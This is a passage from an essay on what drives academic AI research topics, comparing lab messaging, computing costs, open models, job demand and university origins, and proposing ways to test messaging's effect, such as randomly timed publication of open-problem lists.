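| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The methods worked | Topics grow when there is good evidence for a method, whoever announces it, and shrink when it fails |
| Computing got cheaper | All topics that need a lot of computing grow gradually, with no jump after a post |
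| Students and employers wanted the skill | Students move first, especially where there are many AI jobs |
| Open models made the work possible | Papers jump when people can download a model, mostly in work that needs its parameters |
| Universities had the ideas first | Academic papers come before the lab's post, and the topic spreads through supervisors and co-authors |

Cheaper computing is the least convincing explanation for the sudden changes. The share of ICLR papers with terms related to language models nearly doubled in one year, and computing costs do not fall that abruptly. Reinforcement learning can also use a lot of computing, but its share of papers barely rose. Cheaper computing is more plausible as a cause of deep learning's gradual growth over the previous decade.

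The methods' success matters more than the labs' messaging. Diffusion models took off after a paper from Berkeley, without a frontier lab to introduce them. But although GPT-3 had impressive results and a long paper from OpenAI, language models remained a minor conference subject until ChatGPT made them easy to try. ChatGPT was not an open model, so ease of use seems to have mattered more than being free to download.

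Students' career plans cannot explain the whole change, because Jurgens found that established researchers changed subject too. But professors and universities need students and funding, so they have their own reasons to follow the job market. One academic told Berman and colleagues that the "enormous amount of money" in AI had a "gravitational influence" on universities, and that every university now had an AI institute.

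Some ideas that labs made famous came from universities. Yue gives the example of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Researchers at Cornell University developed it in 2006, and Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google extended it to neural networks in 2015. A conference rejected the Google paper and it was never formally published, but it had more than 14,000 citations by May 2023. Google's name may have helped make distillation so popular after the paper, but so may the evidence that it worked on Google's large speech and image systems.

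Labs can also influence several of the other possible causes. A launch post may persuade students that they need a skill and employers that they should ask for it. An estimate that adjusts for student demand would then leave out part of the messaging's effect.

The effect of one cause can also depend on another, so that messaging has no single share of the change. Suppose 10 researchers would change subject after a post alone, 40 after a free tool alone, and 100 after both. The post adds 10 researchers without the tool and 60 with it. The tool adds 90 when the post is already there, so crediting the post with 60 and the tool with 90 would count 150 changes of subject when there were only 100.

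### Better tests

Lists of open problems can help show the effect of messaging that comes without tools. Anthropic's alignment team published such a list in 2025 and offered no support for the work. A researcher could ask the team which problems it almost included, then compare how often academics took up the listed and unlisted ones. The team presumably left some out for good reasons, but the omitted problems would still be a closer match to the listed ones than an unrelated topic would be.

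A lab could improve on this by choosing at random what to publish. The political scientist Gary King persuaded news outlets to let his team randomise when they ran stories on particular subjects. He told the Harvard Gazette that scientists need to tell journalists what to publish, "preferably at random times", and that this seems crazy from a journalist's point of view. It should be easier for a lab. If it had 40 open problems, it could publish a random 20 now and the rest a year later, then count the papers on each. No other test would separate the effect of the message from the merits of the topic so well, and the lab would lose very little.

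Accidents of timing could serve the same purpose as the newspaper strike. Some research posts appear on the day a rival launches a major model, and probably get less attention as a result. If academics take up the subjects of those posts less often than the subjects of similar posts published on quiet days, the difference in attention is the likely reason. The test works only when the overlap is accidental, because a lab might deliberately release a weak result on a busy day.

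The effect of messaging is easier to isolate when a lab stops promoting a topic but the research tools stay available. Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but it also reported negative results, which could explain any decline in academic work on them. The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team may be a better case. OpenAI closed the team without presenting new evidence against its research topics, and the code for weak-to-strong generalization was already public. A researcher could compare the change in the number of papers on that topic after May 2024 with the change for safety topics the team had not promoted. The prospect of more grants disappeared at the same time, so the researcher could also separately examine academics who had never applied for one.

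Comparing teams that scored just above a funder's cutoff with teams that scored just below it could isolate the effect of money, because both groups read the same message in the call for proposals. This is the fairest comparison of funded and unfunded teams, and the Alignment Project's applicants would allow it.

One programme is unlikely to provide enough cases. If 16 of 20 teams just above the cutoff and 10 of 20 just below it were still working on the subject two years later, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 28 points either way. Several funders would have to pool their scores, including those of rejected applicants, which they rarely publish.
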